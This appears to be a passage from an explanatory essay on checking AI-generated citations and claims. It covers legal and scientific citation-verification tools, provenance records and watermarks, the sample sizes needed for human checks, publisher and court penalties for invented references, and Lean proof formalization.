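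For every 100 citation errors in the benchmark, GPT-5 with access to legal databases and the web caught about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, caught about 63 and raised about 20. A lawyer checking her own brief may accept the extra false alarms to catch more errors, but a court clerk with hundreds of filings may not. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error. Errors are probably rarer in ordinary briefs, so both tools would raise more false alarms for each real error there.

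GPT-5 caught 95% of misquotations and 83% of false accounts of a decision, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack page numbers. Missing records also caused false alarms. Of 132 correct citations that returned nothing from CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, therefore recommend free access to all opinions. They point to Canada's free case database, CanLII, although it did not allow automated access when they wrote.

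Web addresses are easier to check. Models that tested their links with urlhealth, the tool by Rao and colleagues, gave almost no links that were confirmed dead. But the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of their links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or had a paywall. Most of these links probably work, since 89% of a sample led to a live or access-restricted page when the researchers tried them in a browser. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the check but kept proposing addresses that had failed it.

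### How software judges support

A reference can pass all these tests and still be the wrong one. In *Agent Skill*, Turner (2026) describes citing a 2009 paper by Vicens and Bourne when he meant their 2007 paper. Both papers exist, so someone would have to compare the claim with the cited paper's content to find the mistake.

*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that makes this comparison for peer reviewers. It first finds the sentences with citations and matches each citation to the part of the sentence it is meant to support, so "Relvanol reduces falls [12] and is well tolerated [13]" becomes two claims. The tool then looks for a free copy of each cited work and selects relevant passages. From these passages, a language model judges whether the claim is supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to decide. The reviewer sees the passage beside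 the verdict and makes the final decision.

Much of the difficulty is in finding the full text and the right passage, which the tool must do before it can judge whether a reference supports a claim. The tool found the full text of 57.6% of 992 references. It found 86% in computer science and physics but only 35% in biomedicine. In 68% of cases where it searched a full paper, its top three passages included one that human annotators had marked. If both rates applied to a medical manuscript, the tool would find the right passage for only about a quarter of the references (0.35 × 0.68 = 24%).

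In a test on eight manuscripts with 145 citations, the tool's verdict matched the annotator's 71% of the time. In most disagreements, the tool chose "partially supported" where the annotator had accepted the claim, a difference a reviewer can correct quickly. But on a collection of biomedical citations, accuracy was 72% when partial support counted as support and 32% when it did not. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless developers explain how they counted partially supported claims.

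*GANDR* (2026) reports weaker agreement for a checker of legal answers. Two annotators with legal training gave the same one of four verdicts in 88.5% of cases. The checker matched the verdicts on which they agreed in 45.8% of cases. Some agreement occurs by chance, and the measure kappa adjusts for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance alone would produce about 25% agreement on this test, so kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.85 between the annotators and 0.28 between them and the checker. The checker often correctly marked a claim as lacking full support but gave the wrong reason. The test seems to have included equal numbers of each verdict, which makes it harder than ordinary text, where more claims may be sound. But the annotators saw only the claims the software had extracted, so the test could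 not count any claims the software had missed.

The grading scale can also understate errors that matter to a reader. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) sets out six grades: unrelated, peripheral, misreported, contradicted, partially supported and accurate. The first four are major errors. A claim that overgeneralises counts as partially supported, which is a minor error. "Relvanol reduces falls in older people", cited to the trial, would get this grade, although the omission of the words about hip surgery led the doctor to prescribe the drug to the wrong patient.

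### Citing an exact quotation

Most citations point to a whole document, so the reader has to find the passage. A chatbot could instead quote the words "in patients over 70 recovering from hip surgery" from the relvanol abstract, and software could check the quote against the original. The doctor would see at once that the trial did not include people like her patient.

Software can check a quotation by matching it against the source text, with some allowance for line breaks and hyphens, so no judgement from a language model is needed. Liu and colleagues created misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, such as "exclusions" for "carve-outs". GPT-5 missed about one in 20 of these, but a letter-by-letter comparison with the opinion would catch them all. *RIGOURATE* (2026) makes misquotation less likely by using software to number every sentence in a paper. The model then identifies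 its evidence by sentence number, so it does not have to copy the text.

A matched quotation can still mislead. The words "relvanol reduced falls" would match a paper containing the sentence "We found no evidence that relvanol reduced falls at home". Showing the whole sentence would solve that problem, but the quotation could still leave out important information. The abstract doesn't mention kidney disease, so even a complete and accurate quotation from it would not warn the doctor about that or mention the other four trials. A match also doesn't show that the quoted sentence is true or that the chatbot's conclusion follows from it.

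### When the checker repeats the writer's mistake

A language model that checks another model's work may make the same mistakes. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an AI research system that checks its own papers. It compares numbers with the experiment's log, but it checks each citation by prompting a language model once to judge whether the cited abstract supports the claim. If that model tends to read "may help to prevent" as "prevents", as models often do when summarising, it will approve a claim that drops the "may help to".

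Suppose two judges each miss 20% of unsupported claims. The share that both miss would be 4% if their mistakes were independent and 20% if they missed the same claims. The figure for current models probably lies in between. Models from different companies favoured many of the same papers when choosing references, so a second company's model is not a fully independent judge. The models used for *RIGOURATE* largely agreed on which passages counted as evidence, but they could still all have overlooked the same one.

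Outside evidence seems to help more than a second opinion. In the legal benchmark, GPT-5 caught 58% of errors when it had only the excerpt and 84% when it could search. But Shi and colleagues found that commercial chatbots did not reliably search even when told to, and that it was often unclear where their evidence came from. Anyone can reproduce the result of a database lookup, an exact quotation match or a comparison of numbers.

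### Records of where a text came from

These checks are easier if the source has a stable name and the text carries some record of its origin. Five kinds of record help with different parts of the checking.

| Record | What it can show | How it gets lost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | Which work a reference means | Authors omit it or attach it to another work | Standard for journal articles |
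| Retraction notice | That a journal has withdrawn a paper | Copies and later citations omit it | Catalogues and some reference checkers include it |
| Web archive | What a page contained on a given date | The archive never saved the page | Link checkers use it |
| Signed content record (C2PA) | Who signed a file and what they declared about its history | Screenshots, copying and some uploads remove it | Mostly images and video |
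| Watermark | That a particular model probably wrote a text | Rewriting and translation weaken it | Google introduced one for Gemini's text in 2024 |

The most common persistent identifier for research papers is the DOI, a code that leads to a registered record and to the paper's current address. Of the 931 papers in the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, 95% had one. The researchers gave the models a tool that fetches the registered record, so the models could correct their entries instead of relying on memory. The share of entirely correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

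Names are less dependable than identifiers. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) compared millions of references with lists of suspected predatory journals, which charge authors but provide little real review. The software based 19.6% of its initial strict "predatory" labels on evidence about an unrelated journal or other venue. Identifiers can also fail, since two of the invented references that İlter found carried the correct identifier of a real paper.

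A retraction notice is attached only to the retracted paper's record. If a journal retracted the relvanol trial, a doctor who looked up the review that cites it would see no warning. To find the retraction, a tool would have to check every paper in the review's reference list. This is feasible because catalogues flag most retractions correctly, but the doctor's chatbot would have to do it every time.

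The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed records. The software or camera that creates a file adds a statement about its origin and edits, along with a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can then detect a later change to the file. The record can also list the files that went into a new one, so a signed summary could name the review as its source. But if a doctor copies one sentence from the summary into an email, the record isn't copied with it.

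A watermark is in the wording itself, so it can survive copying. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7. A text with 130 such words is more than four standard deviations above 100, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. If someone rewrites half of it, the count falls to about 115, which about one in 50 ordinary texts would reach. Short factual sentences are hard to mark because the model has few ways to write "42 of 200 patients fell". Users can also turn the watermark off in models that anyone can download.

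Watermarks could help developers keep their own models' output out of training data, but they don't link a claim to its source. Proving where a claim came from also doesn't make it true. A signature on the chatbot's answer could prove which company's model wrote it, when, and that the model used the review, but the answer would still be wrong for the doctor's patient. With a complete record of the chain, she could trace the answer back to the trial report, but somebody would still have to compare the two to notice that the hip surgery and the kidney exclusion were missing from the answer.

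## How much human reading and checking must remain

A family doctor can't open the trial report behind every answer a chatbot gives her. But a hospital that provides the chatbot to its doctors can check a well-chosen sample of the answers, and could learn a lot about the rest from it.

### What a sample can show

Suppose the hospital draws *n* claims at random from the chatbot's answers, and a person who compares them with their sources finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

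*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Finding no errors in 60 checked claims therefore puts the error rate below about 5%, and finding none in 300 puts it below 1%. One error among the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%. These limits hardly depend on the total number of claims, so 300 checks are as informative for ten million claims as for ten thousand. At the pace of the two students who checked claims for *HalluHard*, 300 checks would take 25 hours.

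A small sample can't show that an error is very rare. Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit and concluded that these tools almost never invent references. This is plausible, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. But even if all 100 were real, the test would rule out only rates of invention above 3%, which is 11 times the estimated rate in PubMed Central.

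The sample has to be random because the claims that are easiest to check may not be typical. Someone who checked only claims with free sources would skip much of the medical literature. Errors also cluster, so 300 claims from 300 different answers are more informative than 300 claims from ten long reports. If the developer updates the chatbot, the hospital needs a new sample.

Random checks are a poor way to find rare but serious errors. If one claim in 1,000 could injure a patient, 300 random checks would miss every such claim 74% of the time. People should therefore also check claims where an error could do serious harm, such as those about doses, excluded patients or the evidence behind a treatment guideline. Review articles deserve particular attention because, as the *Lancet* team warned, guidelines often rest on them (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers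 that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*). For all these claims, the checker should read the whole source, not just the cited passage. For example, one guideline author who read the full relvanol report could warn every doctor who follows the guideline.

### Who has to check

Most of the new rules make authors responsible for checking and punish those who don't. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for anyone whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked language-model output, such as an invented reference. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue would have to accept their papers before arXiv would take them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). By July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, was describing a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026), under which authors can ask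 for reinstatement after the year and arXiv will require peer review only in some cases, typically for three papers. TechSpot reports that moderators have to verify the evidence and that authors can appeal before a ban becomes final.

How well the penalty deters people depends on how many offenders arXiv catches. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that thousands of such manuscripts are expected every year, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. He argued that authors would have little reason to change if arXiv punished only a few. No figures on the effect seem to exist yet. Both large audits of invented references end before the announcement, and any fall in the rate since then could be due to better models.

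There is better evidence that screening catches invented references. The organisers of ACL 2026, a language technology conference, found them in over 100 papers they had already accepted. Software flagged the references, and senior organisers confirmed that the works did not exist. Peer reviewers had caught many other cases earlier but missed these. The organisers rejected the papers, whose authors now have to resubmit them through the normal process. Sakai and colleagues attribute some failures of peer review to workload, since reviewers often get many papers on unfamiliar topics and may have their own submissions rejected if their reviews are late.

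Other venues are adopting similar measures. In 2026, NeurIPS makes authors fully responsible for their references, including those that AI helped write, and ICLR, another machine-learning conference, has hired a company to check citations during review, according to Fortune (2026). The *Lancet* team wants all publishers to check references before peer review.

Courts have punished invented citations for longer, with discouraging results. In February 2025 a federal court in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", in a ruling that Liu and colleagues quote. Charlotin's count of court decisions on invented material has nearly tripled since the end of 2025, though part of the rise may be due to judges looking harder. Some judges now require lawyers to certify that a person has checked any text written by AI. But most cases involve people representing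 themselves, who may never have heard of the penalties. Liu and colleagues say courts' instructions for these people don't mention AI, and they recommend adding warnings and free citation-checking tools. That seems more promising than higher fines for people who believed a case was real.

Wikipedia's guidance puts the burden on "the editor who adds or restores" text known to come from a language model. Notabilias' *Footnotes that point to nothing* (2026), a post by a consultancy that drafts Wikipedia entries for clients, quotes this rule. The rule makes sense because a model can write in seconds a paragraph that takes an hour to check. Otherwise, other editors would have to disprove each reference before removing the text. The post adds that reviewers now open links and search for titles, but gives no figures on how many invented references still get through.

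### When a computer can check the argument

In mathematics, people can leave much of the line-by-line reading to a proof checker. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used it to check the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

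The Lean formalization exposed many small errors in the published proof and 34 noteworthy deviations that Axiom had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) concludes that the theorem is true but the original proof was wrong. The Lean version proves it differently.

Lean checks proofs, but it can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. A careless translation into Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts this false statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

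In the classification project, about 5,600 lines contain the definitions that give the final statement its meaning. That is roughly one line in every 7,700, so the proof checker has greatly reduced how much people must read. But the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would have been false and a proof impossible. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that lets too many groups onto the list, because the claim that every finite simple group is on it could still be true.

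A formal proof can also be correct but prove a different claim from the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper could assume so. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. One estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but anyone who cites the paper for that estimate can't rely on the Lean check.

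*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such mistranslations happen. An agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as valid code, but only 57.7% also kept the original meaning, according to two model judges. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong. Newer models did much better. The judges rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review found real errors in only four. Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly grading its own work. However, the same review procedure had agreed well with human reviewers on the earlier agent's output.

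A formal version is easier to check when people can easily compare it with the written one. Axiom has formalized the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* explains that permanent tags connect each Lean declaration to the original text.

### When nobody can prove the answer

Law has a partial equivalent of a proof checker. The text of a ruling settles what the court wrote, but the two sides often dispute whether the ruling supports a lawyer's argument.

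For relvanol, software can confirm that 42 patients falling instead of 60 is a 30% reduction. It can't determine from the report whether nurses recorded every fall, or whether the patients who dropped out were the ones who felt dizzy. Finding out takes someone with the original data and experience of how trials go wrong. Other researchers also have to repeat the trial, and interpreting their results takes judgement. If relvanol does reduce falls by 30%, a second trial of the same size would have only about a 55% chance of a statistically significant result. A chatbot that reported a non-significant repeat as "relvanol does not work" would be citing a real trial but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

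People learn to judge methods largely by reading whole papers, including bad ones. If young doctors read only summaries, fewer of them will later be able to settle a disputed flag or notice that a trial excluded patients it should have included. Hospitals and journals could use their random checks as training, since each check requires someone to open a source and decide what it supports. It is unclear how much practice people need to learn to judge methods.

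Mathematicians face a similar problem even when a theorem is certain. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. They describe a team that tried to clean up AI-generated code for a result on sphere packing, then found it easier to start again, still with AI's help. They also say that mathematicians learn how to improve their concepts by writing formal proofs by hand, and that they don't learn this from millions of lines that no person has read.

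### Authors, screening software or AI readers

Some people want authors to read everything they cite. ACL's policy comes close by requiring authors to confirm manually that every source exists and is relevant. Authors are suited to this work because they know what each source is meant to support, and one author's reading can spare thousands of readers the same work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, argued that when authors have plainly not checked a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". That seems too strong for a sound paper with one bad reference. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) describes a dispute over whether conferences should retract such papers or let authors correct them.

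The rule is also unrealistic if it means reading every source in full, since scholars cite many works that have little influence on their own work. It would be easier to defend a narrower rule that authors read the sources their conclusions depend on and at least open the others.

A second view is that automated screening is enough if authors can appeal to a person. The ACL case supports this, because the software found what expert reviewers had missed, and human confirmation protected honest authors from false alarms. But appeals correct only false flags, since nobody appeals when the software overlooks an error. To find out what it misses, a conference would have to check a random sample of the papers that passed. Screening is also much better at finding invented references than omissions.

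The third view is that AI readers will soon be more reliable than people, and on some tasks they may be already. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5 on court briefs filed before 2022, it found more than ten citation mistakes that the lawyers had missed, such as volume "216" in place of "276". In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when two human reviewers agreed about a translation, the model judges agreed with them about as often as the third reviewer did. An AI reader could also open the full relvanol report every time a doctor asked about it, which no hospital could pay a person to do.

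Someone still has to establish that the AI readers are reliable, and agreement between models is weak evidence because they tend to make the same mistakes. Human checks get harder to use as the models improve. To show that an AI reader makes fewer than one error per 1,000 claims, people would need to check 3,000 claims without finding an error, which would take about 250 hours at the students' pace. Those students disagreed with each other on 7.5% of decisions about content, so most apparent errors by such a reader would be the checkers' own mistakes. The checkers would have to return to the source together for each disagreement, which is slow but requires far less reading than checking every claim.
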